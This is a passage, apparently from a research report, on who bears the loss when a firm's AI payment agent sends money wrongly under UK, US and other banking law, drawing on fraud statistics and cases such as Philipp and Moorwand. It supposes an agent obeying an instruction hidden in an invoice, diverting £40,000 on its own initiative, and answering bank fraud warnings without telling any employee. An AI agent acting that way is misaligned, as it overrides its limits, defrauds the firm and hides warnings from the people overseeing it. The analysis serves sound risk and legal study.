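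However, a bank that wants to keep its business customers happy has good reason to set a higher alert threshold for them, because false alarms can do them more harm and fraud appears to be rarer among them. One provider told Frontier Economics that business payments are typically larger and that holding them can disrupt payroll, supply chains or property deals. Open Banking reports that business fraud rates on its payments are well below those for consumers. If only 5 of the million payments were diverted, the same system would catch 3 and still raise 1,000 false alarms, so 0.3% of its alerts would be right.

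A single firm would get far fewer false alarms than the bank. With 400 supplier payments a month and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would get one every two and a half months. Even at ten times that rate, it would get only four a month, which an employee could deal with in an hour. A firm worried about its agent could reasonably ask the bank to use a lower alert threshold for the agent's login and send the extra alerts to a named employee. The firm's staff would then do most of the checking, so the bank would have less reason to refuse.

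### What a UK bank may do after an alert

*The Payment Services Regulations 2017* normally require a payer's bank to get the money to the payee's bank by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have allowed a longer delay if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty "perpetrated by a person other than the payer". If the agent's instruction arrives on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds and notify the firm. It can then hold the payment until the end of Friday at the latest, and only to make enquiries of the firm or others, such as the receiving bank or the police.

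The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains that the bank's suspicion must rest on objective facts. An unusual payment justifies further enquiry but is not necessarily suspicious, since many customers have good reasons for erratic payments. A high score for being out of character may therefore not be enough to justify the longer delay. The power to delay covers only sterling payments within the UK and excludes card payments that the merchant initiates. The bank must reimburse any interest and charges that the delay causes, such as a supplier's late fee.

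When a firm's AI agent makes a payment, the payer is the firm, because it holds the account. If an outsider tricked the agent with a false email, someone "other than the payer" has committed fraud and the bank can use the power. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* notes that this person may be the payee. An employee who stole through the agent would probably count too, since a company and its employee are separate persons in law.

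The wording of the bank's power to delay a payment is a poor fit for an agent that diverts money on its own initiative. Software is not a legal person, and there may be no dishonest human involved. The Financial Conduct Authority confirms that a bank cannot use the power if it suspects the payer of the fraud, but that doesn't settle the matter, because here the payer is the firm, which is the victim. On a literal reading, nobody has committed a fraud that would justify the delay.

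This gap may be narrower in practice than it looks. The bank needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion, and on Monday it usually can't know who is behind the payment. If £40,000 is going to a two-week-old account that somebody empties every evening, the bank can reasonably suspect a human fraudster, even if that turns out to be wrong. The wording would matter more if the agent's odd behaviour were the only warning sign. Even then, the bank could phone the firm before the ordinary deadline. It could also refuse the payment if the usual conditions for refusal applied, since the delay power doesn't change them.

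Businesses above the smallest size can agree with their bank that the delay rules won't apply to them, so the firm should check its contract with the bank. The regulations also let the bank give notice of a delay "in an agreed manner". If the agreed manner is a message to an inbox that the agent manages, the agent will receive the bank's reasons for suspicion and can answer its questions, so the control fails the decision test however good the detection was. As with call-backs, the notice should go to a named person.

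If the receiving bank knows or suspects that a criminal's account holds the proceeds of fraud, it must comply with anti-money-laundering law before letting the money leave. It can also hold an incoming payment if releasing the money would break that law. In the Financial Conduct Authority's view, it would not then be liable for missing the usual deadline for crediting the payee.

### What US banks must do under Nacha's 2026 rules

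The UK regulations permit a bank to delay a payment, while Nacha's new ACH rules require the parties to look for fraud. Sending and receiving banks must have procedures reasonably intended to identify payments that may be unauthorised or made under "false pretenses", and must review those procedures at least once a year. The rules first applied to sending banks and the largest other users in March 2026. ePayResources' *Phase 2 of Fraud Monitoring Rules in Effect* confirms that Nacha removed the remaining volume thresholds on 19 June, so even a business that sends a few payments a month now has this duty.

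Nacha defines false pretenses as inducing a payment by misrepresenting who one is, whom one acts for or who owns the receiving account. This covers a fraudster who poses as a supplier and provides new bank details. American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026* classes such frauds as a type of authorised push payment fraud. But the definition excludes scams involving fake, non-existent or poor-quality goods and services.

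As in the UK, the wording refers to a person, so it may not cover an agent that misstates who owns an account on its own initiative. The payment might still count as unauthorised if the agent had exceeded its permission. A bank monitoring payments doesn't have to decide which kind it is, because it has to look for both.

Nacha's rules don't require banks to screen every payment, and banks can monitor payments after processing them, when the money may already be gone. If the sending bank suspects a payment, it can stop processing it, question the firm, ask the receiving bank about the account, or request a freeze or return. The receiving bank can delay the payee's access to the money while it investigates, or send the money back. Nacha presents these steps as options and says the rules don't change who is liable under the Uniform Commercial Code.

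A firm that uses an AI agent should look closely at its own duty to monitor payments. Nacha suggests that businesses control changes to their suppliers' payment details, which is sound advice if the agent can't make those changes alone. The sending bank may consider the firm's procedures when designing its own if it has a reasonable basis for doing so, such as a contract and proper oversight. If the agent runs those procedures, the bank is partly relying on the agent to monitor itself. Software companies that process ACH payments for the firm have the same duty to monitor, which helps when the firm's bank sees only a single transfer to the software company.

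### How three diversions would look to the bank

Monitoring has the best chance of catching the redirected payment. The firm's bank has paid the packaging company at one account for years, and the agent now tries to send £40,000 to a different one. If the new account is a mule account, the receiving bank may see a large corporate payment enter an account that normally receives someone's wages. When an outsider has tricked the agent, the payment also clearly falls within the UK power to delay payments and Nacha's definition of false pretenses. The bank's query is the weak point, because an agent deceived by the fraudster's email will confirm the new details.

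UK fraud figures are consistent with this. UK Finance separates fraud in which a criminal redirects money meant for somebody else from fraud in which the customer pays the intended payee, who is dishonest. Redirection accounted for over half of APP losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to dishonest payees rose by 35% in 2025, to £437m. UK Finance says name checks and warnings may help with redirection, but customers who trust the payee tend to ignore warnings. Most victims were consumers, and the figures depend partly on which frauds criminals choose to attempt.

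The invented supplier is more like a dishonest payee. The sending bank might query a first payment of £40,000 to a new company. The receiving bank might notice that the company's account is only a few weeks old, but so are the accounts of many honest start-ups. If the money leaves at once for several personal accounts, the receiving bank may recognise a mule account. If the money stays in the account, or is spent on what look like normal business expenses, there is little to notice. The legal position is also less certain. A human accomplice who lied about the company would give a UK bank grounds to delay the payment. Under Nacha's rules, a company that uses its own name and supplies nothing may fall within the exception for non-existent goods.

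Monitoring may also get worse over time at catching payments to the invented supplier. Nobody complains about the payment, so the bank records it as legitimate. The Hertha models depended on confirmed cases of crime. A bank that trains its models on its own records would be training them to classify payments like this one as normal.

With the unwanted purchase, the evidence about the recipient misleads the bank. The computing vendor's account is many years old, hundreds of businesses pay into it, and no one has reported it for fraud, all of which lowers the risk score. The only warning sign is that the firm has never spent so much on computing, which is unusual but not suspicious. The vendor has done nothing dishonest, so the UK delay power probably doesn't apply, and Nacha's definition of false pretenses doesn't cover the payment either. A phone call to the right person at the firm would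 quickly expose the diversion, but a bank with a thousand alerts to review will call about the likely mule accounts first.

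## Do the rules on authorised push payment fraud cover a payment made by the firm's own agent?

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have had to refund many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster deceives the payer into sending money. The firm with 400 suppliers is too large to be covered. A very small business might get a refund if an outsider deceived its AI agent, although the regulator wrote the rules with human payers in mind and left several points open. If the agent diverted the money on its own initiative, the rules almost certainly would not cover the payment.

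### What a bank has to refund

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) explains how a claim works. The customer reports the fraud to the sending bank, which must notify the receiving bank within two hours. The sending bank alone decides whether the claim qualifies. It normally has five business days to pay. It can pause this period while it waits for information, but it must close the claim within 35 business days. Once it has refunded the customer, it can collect half the money from the receiving bank.

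The sending bank can deduct up to £100 from a claim. If an eligible business lost £40,000 and its bank deducted the full £100, the business would get £39,900, and the sending and receiving banks would each pay £19,950.

Banks have to refund at most £85,000 per claim, so a business that lost £200,000 could be left £115,000 short. The regulator had earlier set the maximum at £415,000, according to Better Regulation's *PSR issues policy statement confirming maximum level of reimbursement* (2024). The lower limit affects few victims, and Frontier Economics found that it covers more than 95% of the value of reimbursable claims. Some banks choose to refund more than the limit.

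The rules apply to Faster Payments and CHAPS transfers between UK accounts, including those that an open banking company starts for the customer. They don't apply to Bacs, cards, cheques or payments abroad. A business that pays its suppliers by Bacs therefore can't claim for those payments under these rules, even if a fraudster deceived it. The rules also exclude civil disputes, such as a complaint that a genuine supplier's goods were faulty or never arrived.

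### Which businesses do the rules protect?

The rules protect individuals, small charities and microenterprises. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 20 (July 2024)* (2024), which binds the banks, sets the limits. A charity must have an annual income below £1m. A microenterprise must employ fewer than ten people and have either an annual turnover or a balance sheet total of no more than €2m.

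If the firm with 400 suppliers employs 60 people, its headcount alone excludes it, whatever its turnover or balance sheet. Its £24m annual spending on suppliers would not be enough to exclude it, since a trading company with eight employees could turn over £30m and still qualify if it held little stock and kept its balance sheet total below €2m. AI agents may make such companies more common by letting a few people handle a large volume of business. The direction refers to "persons", so the agents presumably don't count towards the ten.

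The rest of the definition therefore matters mainly to very small businesses. Suppose a design studio with seven employees lets an AI agent pay its bills by Faster Payments, and the agent sends £40,000 to the wrong account. The table compares the direction's requirements with two versions of this case.

| Requirement | An outsider deceives the agent | The agent diverts the money itself |
|---|---|---|
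| A person acts fraudulently or dishonestly | Yes | No, because software is not a person |
| That person manipulates, deceives or persuades the customer | Unclear if only the agent saw the message | No |
| The customer authorises the payment | Probably, if an employee approved it. Unclear if the agent sent it alone | The same |
| The money goes to a UK account that the customer doesn't control | Usually | Usually |
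| The payment goes to the wrong recipient or serves the wrong purpose | Yes | Yes |
| The customer is not a party to the fraud | Yes | Probably, unless the agent's conduct counts as the studio's |

### When an outsider deceives the agent

Suppose a fraudster posing as the studio's printer emails the agent new bank details. The agent treats the email as genuine and pays £40,000 into the fraudster's account. If an employee had done the same, this would be an ordinary case of APP fraud.

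The direction doesn't say whether somebody who deceives a customer's software has deceived the customer. The studio could reasonably argue that they have, because a company can only be deceived through whoever acts for it, and the studio chose the agent to read its invoices. The regulator also says that the rules cover every type of APP fraud, regardless of the method. A bank could reply that only people can be deceived, and that feeding false data to software is closer to hacking. The Fraud Act 2006 deals with a similar problem by stating that a person can make a false representation to a machine even if no human receives it, but the direction has no equivalent provision.

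It is also uncertain whether the studio authorised the payment. The direction requires the payer's "explicit consent" to the payment or to a series of payments that includes it. The studio could argue that it consented to a series when it set the agent up to pay its bills. But the Payment Systems Regulator takes a narrower view of payments that accountants and lawyers make for clients, which it says are potentially covered if the client "personally authorised" the payment. The studio would meet that test if its owner had approved the £40,000 on her phone, but might not if the agent had sent it under a general permission.

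Elsewhere, the guidance gives the studio some support by saying that the rules cover accounts from which a customer authorises payments "indirectly through an agent". This almost certainly means an agent in the legal sense, and it describes the account rather than the fraud. Still, it suggests that the regulator didn't expect every customer to approve every payment in person. The guidance also says that the direction prevails where the two differ, so the direction's wider wording about a series of payments may count for more.

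A fraudster might hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to ignore the printer's usual account and pay another one. The direction's word "manipulate" fits this well. But the regulator also says that if a customer hands control of an account to a fraudster, payments the fraudster then makes fall outside the rules, though they may count as unauthorised under other regulations. A bank could argue that the hidden instruction gave the fraudster control of the agent, and so of the account. A false invoice with no hidden instruction is easier to fit within the rules, because the agent is still doing its task of paying the studio's bills, but with false information.

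An employee's approval gives somebody a chance to stop the payment. Given these uncertainties, approval is also valuable because it makes the payment look much more like the cases the regulator had in mind.

### When the agent diverts the money itself

If the agent redirects the £40,000 on its own initiative, the payment doesn't meet the first requirement, because no person has acted dishonestly. The UK power to delay suspicious payments also depends on fraud by a person, but the bank needs only reasonable grounds to suspect it. To get a refund, the studio would have to show that the fraud happened.

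A human accomplice might change the answer. If someone had set up the invented supplier and sent the studio false invoices, that person would have acted dishonestly, and the case would resemble the one in which an outsider deceives the agent. The case would be harder to decide if the accomplice had only provided an account and the agent had done the rest, because the accomplice would not have deceived anyone at the studio.

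The bank might also argue that the studio was a party to the fraud, because the agent acted on the studio's behalf. This argument seems weak when the studio is the only victim. The bank probably wouldn't need it, because the studio can't point to a fraudster.

The unwanted purchase falls outside the rules because the computing vendor is honest and delivered what the agent ordered. An agent that pays a genuine invoice twice by mistake hasn't been defrauded either. The listed cheque is also outside the rules, which don't cover cheques.

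The direction says that a customer controls an account only if they can access it and make payments from it. If the agent opened an account in the studio's name and no employee had the login, it is unclear whether the studio would control that account through the agent.

Pay.UK's current scheme rules, *FPS Reimbursement Rules Schedule 4* (2026), still rely on the 2024 direction. The regulator has scheduled a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). The regulator is mainly concerned that some victims get refunds and others don't, but it could also use the consultation to settle, with a single sentence, whether deceiving a customer's software counts as deceiving the customer.

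### If the agent ignores a warning

Even when a claim meets the definition, the bank can refuse it if the customer was grossly negligent, which the regulator describes as a "significant degree of carelessness". The regulator expects customers to take account of specific warnings, report a suspected fraud promptly, answer reasonable questions and cooperate with a report to the police. The bank has to prove gross negligence, and it can't use its contract to shift that burden to the customer.

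If the bank warned that the £40,000 payment was probably a scam and the agent went ahead without telling anyone, no employee ignored the warning, because none saw it. The bank could argue that letting an agent answer fraud warnings was itself grossly negligent. The rules don't address this, and the studio's chances of reimbursement may depend on where it banks. Frontier Economics found that banks rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, but one rejected more than a quarter and others rejected none.

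The duty to report starts when the customer learns of the fraud or suspects it. If the unpaid printer complains to an inbox that the agent manages, the employees may suspect nothing for months. The bank can refuse any claim made more than 13 months after the last fraudulent payment, even if nobody at the studio knew about the fraud.

### Have the rules reduced fraud?

Before October 2024, many large banks followed a voluntary code under which the sending bank usually paid the refund. Receiving banks generally paid nothing. Frontier Economics reports that members of the code refunded 68% of losses in 2023, while other providers refunded 17%. The new rules made refunds compulsory and gave every receiving bank a share of the cost.

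Frontier Economics collected monthly data from 23 providers that handle 95% of Faster Payments, and interviewed banks, consumer groups and others. It dated each scam by when the victim paid, and counted only losses reported within six months, because many of the latest scams had not yet come to light. It compared April to December 2023 with the year from October 2024, adjusting for a peak in fraud each summer. On this comparison, losses fell by 21%, or £73m a year.

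That fall is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the study can't show how much of it the rules caused. The figure also leaves out many investment scams, which victims may take 18 months to report.

Refunds rose from 54% of losses to 65%. The rate at individual providers ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they record fraud differently and some have more customers whose losses fall outside the rules. The regulator's figures are higher because they exclude many ineligible losses. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) gives a refund rate of 88% since the rules began, and A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) gives 97% for claims within the rules' scope. A customer whose claim qualifies is therefore likely to get a refund. Tracing the money is far less useful because it recovers only a small share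 of losses.

Some of the fraud may have moved to payments abroad, which the rules don't cover. Frontier Economics estimate that individuals' losses on these payments rose from £21m in 2023 to £60m in 2025. That £39m increase is more than half the size of the £73m fall. Banks also spent an extra £44m to £56m a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. If the rules caused all of the increase abroad, and if scams that victims are slow to report fell as much as the others, the net effect would be between a loss of £4m and a gain of £8m a year. Frontier Economics think the true figure is better than this, because fraud would probably have grown without the rules.

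### Why did UK Finance report an increase?

UK Finance recorded £576.4m of APP losses in 2025, up 19% from £484.0m in 2024. The two sources count different things. UK Finance counts each loss in the year the bank closed the claim, so its 2025 total includes scams from before the rules began. It also includes payments abroad and losses by businesses of every size.

Investment scams, which have the longest delays, account for £63m of the £92m increase. Without them, UK Finance's figures are £352m in 2023, £326m in 2024 and £355m in 2025. So delayed reports explain much of the increase but probably not all of it. Payments abroad, which grew by £44m between 2023 and 2025, explain some of the rest, although some of those were investment scams too. Frontier Economics says the two sources broadly agree if you leave out investment scams and count losses by the date of the claim. It can therefore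 be true both that victims lost less through the payments that the rules cover and that the total recorded by banks rose.

### How much do businesses lose, and how much do they get back?

Business customers' losses to APP fraud fell by 11% in 2025, although the number of cases rose by 13%. UK Finance's breakdown of the losses includes invoice scams, which redirect payments meant for a real supplier, and CEO scams, in which the fraudster poses as a senior manager and demands an urgent payment.

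| Type of fraud on businesses, 2025 | Cases | Lost | Returned | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice scam | 1,217 | £28.0m | £10.6m | 38% |
| CEO scam | 171 | £4.8m | £1.1m | 23% |
| Goods or services that never arrive | 4,178 | £11.3m | £6.7m | 59% |
| All other types | 1,938 | £31.5m | £16.2m | 51% |
| Total | 7,504 | £75.6m | £34.6m | 46% |

Individuals got back 64% of their losses, and businesses got back 46%. The business figure includes microenterprises, whose banks often had to refund them, so larger firms probably did worse. It also includes money that the receiving bank recovered. A firm with 60 employees may get back some of the money it loses to fraud, but these rules don't entitle it to any.

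Businesses did particularly badly on invoice scams, which most closely resemble an outsider tricking a payment agent into redirecting £40,000. The average loss was about £23,000 per case.

### Does a larger firm benefit indirectly?

A firm outside the rules could still benefit from what banks do to avoid paying refunds. A mule account may receive money from both individuals and companies. If the receiving bank closes it after a fraud on an individual, fraudsters can't use it to take £40,000 from the firm the following week.

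Frontier Economics found that many receiving banks had improved their monitoring of incoming payments or bought tools to identify mule accounts. One bank said that without the new rules it would not have made major changes to its mule controls at the same time as another large project. The five providers with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. Part of that difference may be a return to normal after an unusually bad year, or weak providers catching up, but the difference fits what the banks said in interviews.

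The figures for businesses are less convincing. Their losses to invoice scams fell by 13% in 2025, which could reflect better checks on mule accounts. But they had already fallen from £43.6m in 2020 to £32.3m in 2024, so the 2025 fall may just continue that trend.

Banks also have less reason to protect a larger firm's payments than a consumer's. If a fraudster takes £40,000 from the design studio and the claim succeeds, the receiving bank pays £19,950, but if the money came from the firm with 400 suppliers, neither bank would have to pay anything under the rules. A bank with too many alerts to investigate could save money by starting with payments from individuals and microenterprises. Some providers told Frontier Economics that their work on APP fraud had taken resources from other fraud controls.

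The rules probably give the larger firm some extra protection when an outsider tricks its agent into paying a mule account. They give much less if the agent pays an account with no history of fraud, and none for the unwanted purchase.

### The EU, Australia and Singapore

Other countries' schemes would help the firm little more. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which would entitle customers to a refund if they pay a fraudster posing as their own bank. The European Commission's original proposal limited that refund to consumers, and in any case the refund would not cover a payment to a fraudster posing as a supplier.

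Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, protects small businesses as well as individuals. To get a refund, a victim has to show that a bank or another regulated company failed in its duties, such as the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent scams.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has applied to individuals and sole traders since December 2024. It covers phishing, in which a criminal tricks somebody into revealing their credentials and then uses them to take money. It excludes payments that the victim authorised, so even a sole trader whose agent paid a false invoice would probably have no claim.

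## Who bears the loss when the agent's instruction passed the bank's security check?

The firm usually bears the loss. With 60 employees, it is too large for the UK reimbursement rules, so the ordinary law of bank payments applies. In both the US and England, that law generally lets a bank charge its customer for an instruction that arrived with the right credentials. The firm's best chance of passing the loss to its bank is to show that the bank broke a restriction the firm had given it. In England, the firm may also succeed if the bank had good reason to suspect dishonesty and paid without asking. These rules were made with human wrongdoers in mind, and how far they apply to an AI agent is largely untested.

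### When does a payment order bind a US firm?

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs wires and other commercial payment orders in the US. All 50 states have adopted it in substantially identical form, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (Tang, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin Procter. Suppose the agent at the firm's US arm acts on a fraudster's email and wires $40,000 to the wrong account.

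Section 4A-202 (New York State Senate, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, 2025) gives a bank two ways to hold a firm to a payment order sent by the firm's AI agent. The first is to show that the firm authorised the order or is "otherwise bound by it under the law of agency". The bank would argue that the firm gave the agent credentials to pay suppliers, and that the agent was using them to do so. This argument is strong when an outsider has deceived the agent, because the agent was still trying to pay the firm's bills, but weaker when the agent diverted the money for a purpose of its own.

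The second way works even if nobody authorised the order. The firm and the bank must have agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure, a method for verifying that an order comes from the customer, such as a digital key combined with a code. The bank must also prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any restrictions the firm had placed on the orders it could accept. An agent with genuine credentials will pass almost any such procedure, so the bank can meet all these conditions and still send the $40,000 to the fraudster.

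A judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable by considering what the customer asked for, the size, type and frequency of its usual payments, what other procedures the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. A single password might be enough for a business that pays out $5,000 a month but would be hard to defend for one that pays out $2m.

A firm can lose in advance the argument that its security procedure was unreasonable. The law deems a procedure reasonable if the firm chose it after refusing a reasonable one the bank offered, and agreed in a record to be bound by any payment order that passes it. Firms with AI agents are quite likely to do this. A bank might offer dual authorisation for every wire above $20,000, and the firm might choose a single login instead because it bought the agent to avoid waiting for approvals. If it also agreed to be bound, it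 could hardly argue after losing the $40,000 that one login was too little protection.

### Restrictions that the bank has to follow

For a firm with an AI agent, the most useful part of section 4A-202 is the requirement that the bank follow the customer's restrictions. Suppose the firm tells its bank not to accept any wire above $20,000 to an account added in the past 30 days unless the finance director approves it. If the bank accepts the agent's $40,000 order to such an account without that approval, it can't rely on the security procedure to make the firm pay. The instruction also weakens the bank's argument that the firm authorised the order, since the bank can't reasonably assume the agent may send such a payment alone after being told that it needs approval.

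The restriction has to concern something the bank can check, such as an amount, a payee or an approver. Telling the bank to pay only genuine invoices would achieve little, because the bank never sees the invoices. The bank can also disregard a restriction that conflicts with its agreement with the customer or arrives too late to act on. A firm should therefore read the account agreement first and preferably get the bank to accept the restriction explicitly.

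New York revised this section with effect from 3 June 2026. The old text referred to a "written agreement or instruction", while the new text covers any agreement or instruction "evidenced by a record", including an electronic record. An email or a message through the bank's website may now be enough to impose a restriction. It could also be enough to remove one if the agent can send messages in the firm's name, so the original instruction should name the people who may change it.

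The revision also changes what the bank must prove about the security procedure. The bank must show that it complied with "the bank's obligations" under the procedure, whereas the old text referred to the procedure as a whole. This seems to protect a bank that did its part when the customer didn't. For example, if the firm let its agent read the codes meant for the finance director, the bank could say that it sent the codes to the right address and checked them when they came back.

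### Is an AI agent a "person"?

Even when an unauthorised order has passed a reasonable security procedure, the firm has one more way to avoid the loss. Under section 4A-203, set out in the New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, the bank can't keep the money if the firm proves that neither of two kinds of person caused the order, "directly or indirectly". One is a person the firm had ever entrusted with duties concerning payments or the security procedure. The other is a person who got into the firm's payment systems, or who got, from a source the firm controlled, information that helped to breach the procedure. It makes no difference whether the firm was careless. A firm could succeed if, for example, it proved that a thief had stolen its credentials from the bank.

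The AI agent does the work of somebody entrusted with payment duties, but it may not be a "person". The code's general definition covers individuals, companies and other legal or commercial entities, and software doesn't obviously fit any of these. Read literally, section 4A-203 would then require the bank to return the $40,000 to the firm if the agent diverted it on its own initiative, because no person caused the order.

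A court would probably resist that result, because it would leave a firm better protected against its software than against its own employees. As with cheques, the law puts the risk of trusted insiders on the firm that chose them, and the firm chose the agent too. A court could also reach the same answer simply through the word "indirectly", because an employee with payment duties connected the agent to the account. The firm could reply that setting up software doesn't cause every order the software later sends, much as hiring a bookkeeper doesn't cause the bookkeeper's thefts. But courts haven't needed to decide whether the hiring causes the thefts, because the bookkeeper is also a person with payment duties.

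The firm also bears the burden of proving that neither an employee nor an outsider with access was behind the order. This is hard to prove, and a judge may not be convinced if the best evidence is a log that the agent wrote.

Tang considers disputes between customers and banks largely settled. In Tang's view, a customer that gives its credentials to another person or an AI agent has to accept the payments they make, unless the bank broke its own security procedures or knew that the customer had withdrawn its permission. Most cases would very likely end that way. But Tang's alert doesn't discuss the exception in section 4A-203, where the difference between a human and an AI could matter.

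If the firm wins, section 4A-204 requires the bank to refund the payment with interest (Justia, *Refund of Payment and Duty of Customer to Report*, 2016). The bank can't recover anything from the firm for reporting the problem late, and the two can't agree to remove the duty to refund, according to FindLaw's *Refund of Payment and Duty of Customer to Report*. The code separately bars objections after a year. Banks have more freedom with cheques, where an account agreement can put many losses on the customer. Under Article 4A, a contract can more easily favour the firm, because section 4A-203 lets a bank agree in writing to limit what it may charge for unauthorised orders. A firm with a large account could ask for such a term for payments from its agent's login, though the bank would presumably want something in return.

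### Authority to pay and authority to defraud in England

English law has no direct equivalent of the agreed security procedure. Who bears the loss depends mainly on whether the person who gave the instruction had authority to give it. Lord Leggatt (2023) set out the current law for a unanimous Supreme Court in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*.

In 2018, fraudsters posing as investigators persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Mrs Philipp gave the instructions at her bank's branches and confirmed them by phone. She later argued that Barclays should have refused to carry them out because it had reason to believe someone was defrauding her. The court rejected this argument because a bank must promptly carry out a customer's clear and valid instruction, and it isn't the bank's job to judge whether the payment is wise.

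When someone else gives the instruction on the customer's behalf, however, the bank owes the Quincecare duty, named after a case about a company chairman who misused his company's loan. If the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that an agent in the legal sense is trying to defraud the customer, it must make inquiries before it pays.

Leggatt derived this duty from the law of agency. A company that lets its finance director make payments has not permitted the director to steal, because authority to act for somebody covers only honest acts in that person's interests. Leggatt gave the example of a solicitor, Lord Terrington, who had a power to sign a client's cheques "without restriction" and used one to buy himself a Rolls-Royce. The House of Lords held in 1928 that he had no authority for this purchase, since no sensible client would have meant to allow it.

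A bank can't know what a finance director intends, however, so the law also protects it when it relies on the director's apparent authority. The company has told the bank that the director can give instructions, and the bank can normally rely on that. It loses this protection if it pays without checking when the circumstances would have led a reasonable banker to check. It has then acted outside its mandate, which is the customer's permission to make payments from the account, and must put the money back.

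A customer that claims only the restoration of its balance doesn't have to prove that a phone call would have exposed the fraud. It needs that proof only if it claims further losses, such as the profit on a contract it lost because its account was empty. The customer's carelessness doesn't reduce the claim for the balance either.

This legal distinction between a deceived customer and a dishonest agent matters for AI agents. If a fraudster deceived the firm's agent, the case looks like Mrs Philipp's. The agent was trying to do what the firm wanted, so nothing suggests that it lacked authority. If the agent diverted the £40,000 for its own purposes, the case looks more like Lord Terrington's, provided a court would apply the same reasoning to software.

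### What puts a bank on inquiry?

Daiwa, a stockbroker and investment bank, lost a case of this kind. In 2009 it held about $204m for the company Singularis, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd* (2019). Maan Al Sanea was Singularis' sole shareholder and the only person who could sign for the account. He told Daiwa to pay the money to other companies he controlled, and Daiwa's staff approved the payments.

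CMS's *Supreme Court unanimously dismisses appeal in Singularis v Daiwa* reports that the High Court found "many obvious, even glaring, signs" of fraud. Daiwa knew that Al Sanea's businesses were in serious financial trouble and that Singularis might owe money to other creditors, who would lose out if he emptied the account. According to the UK Supreme Court, the judge reduced the damages by 25% because Al Sanea and the company's inactive directors were also at fault. After *Philipp*, a company in Singularis' position could avoid that reduction by asking the bank to restore its balance instead of claiming damages.

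In July 2026, the Court of Appeal ruled for Moorwand, a payment company, on facts that many people would have found suspicious (*Moorwand Ltd v Gareth Anthony Hamblin & Ors*, Lord Justice Foxton, 2026). Fraudsters had used John Stanfield's stolen identity to set up a company, RND, and open accounts for it with Moorwand. They then persuaded Mr and Mrs Hamblin to pay £160,000 into one of those accounts for a supposed currency trading scheme. Most of the money left within ten days. The fraudsters bought Bitcoin, paid £34,500 to a watch dealer and sent £40,000 to a company called Global Self Drive. The Hamblins sued on RND's behalf, arguing that Moorwand should have realised that the person giving the instructions was stealing from RND.

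Moorwand had several warnings when it opened the accounts. The date of birth on the application differed from the one in the passport. An employee wrote "it looks fake" about a utility bill, and there was no evidence that anyone had asked for another. RND had described itself as a marketing consultancy, a type of business that doesn't usually buy luxury watches.

The trial judge nevertheless found nothing to put Moorwand on inquiry. The instructions had come through the agreed channel, and RND had opened a Bitcoin account at the start, so Moorwand could expect RND to buy Bitcoin. The single expert who advised both sides criticised Moorwand's checks and thought the payments should have raised a suspicion of money laundering, but he wrote that they didn't indicate an attempt to steal from RND. A High Court judge disagreed with the trial judge and ordered Moorwand to restore the £160,000, but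 the Court of Appeal reversed that order.

The appeal in *Moorwand* succeeded because the trial judge had made no error of principle and the evidence allowed his finding. The case therefore doesn't establish that a bank can safely ignore a fake-looking bill. Foxton called the trial judge's view of the evidence favourable to Moorwand, and said he would have had no basis to interfere with the opposite conclusion if the High Court judge had been deciding the question afresh. The case does establish that breaking anti-money-laundering rules isn't enough to make a payment company liable to its customer. The customer has to show that the facts pointed to somebody misusing the customer's own money.

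By either standard, the diverted £40,000 payment is unremarkable for a firm with other bills of that size. According to Leggatt, the number of payments banks handle and the speed customers expect affect how much care is reasonable. A bank would probably need more specific evidence, such as a reliable report that the receiving account belonged to a criminal, or a run of payments from the agent to the same unfamiliar company.

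### What if nobody at the bank saw the payment?

In *Singularis*, bank staff approved the payments. The firm's bank will process most of the agent's instructions automatically, so there may be no banker who noticed anything. Moorwand argued on appeal that its payments had also been automatic, but it had no evidence for this and hadn't raised the point at trial. Foxton therefore left open whether the Quincecare duty applies to automatic payments and, if it does, how much monitoring it requires.

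The law firm Stewarts argues that an alert from a bank's own AI system could take the place of a human's suspicion. If the system flags a possible lack of authority and the bank does nothing, a court might treat the bank as having been put on inquiry. Stewarts acts against banks, so it has an interest in this view, but the reasoning is sensible, since it would be strange if a bank could escape its duty to inquire by replacing attentive staff with software and ignoring what the software found. Stewarts accepts that the test is what the bank's own systems detected, and that a bank isn't careless just because better technology exists elsewhere.

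The alert would also have to cast doubt on the instruction itself. After *Philipp*, an alert that the payee may be running a mule account normally doesn't, because it suggests that an outsider is deceiving the firm. There may be an exception where the bank learns from a source such as the police that fraud lies behind a payment, and the customer doesn't know this. Leggatt said it may then be right for the bank to tell the customer before paying, but he didn't decide the point. Mrs Philipp couldn't use this exception because she already knew where her money was going and how much she was sending. The directors of a firm with an AI agent may know neither. The firm could therefore argue that its bank held information that no person at the firm had, although the bank would answer that the firm knew whatever its agent knew.

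### Consent under the UK payment regulations

Under the separate test in the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment counts as authorised if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form and by the procedure agreed with the bank. If the firm has agreed that signing with a particular digital key shows its consent, every payment the agent signs with that key probably counts as authorised. In *Moorwand*, the High Court judge described the equivalent rule in the 2009 regulations as "purely mechanical". He held that a bank could breach its Quincecare duty by making a payment that satisfied the rule. The Court of Appeal heard no argument on how the two tests interact.

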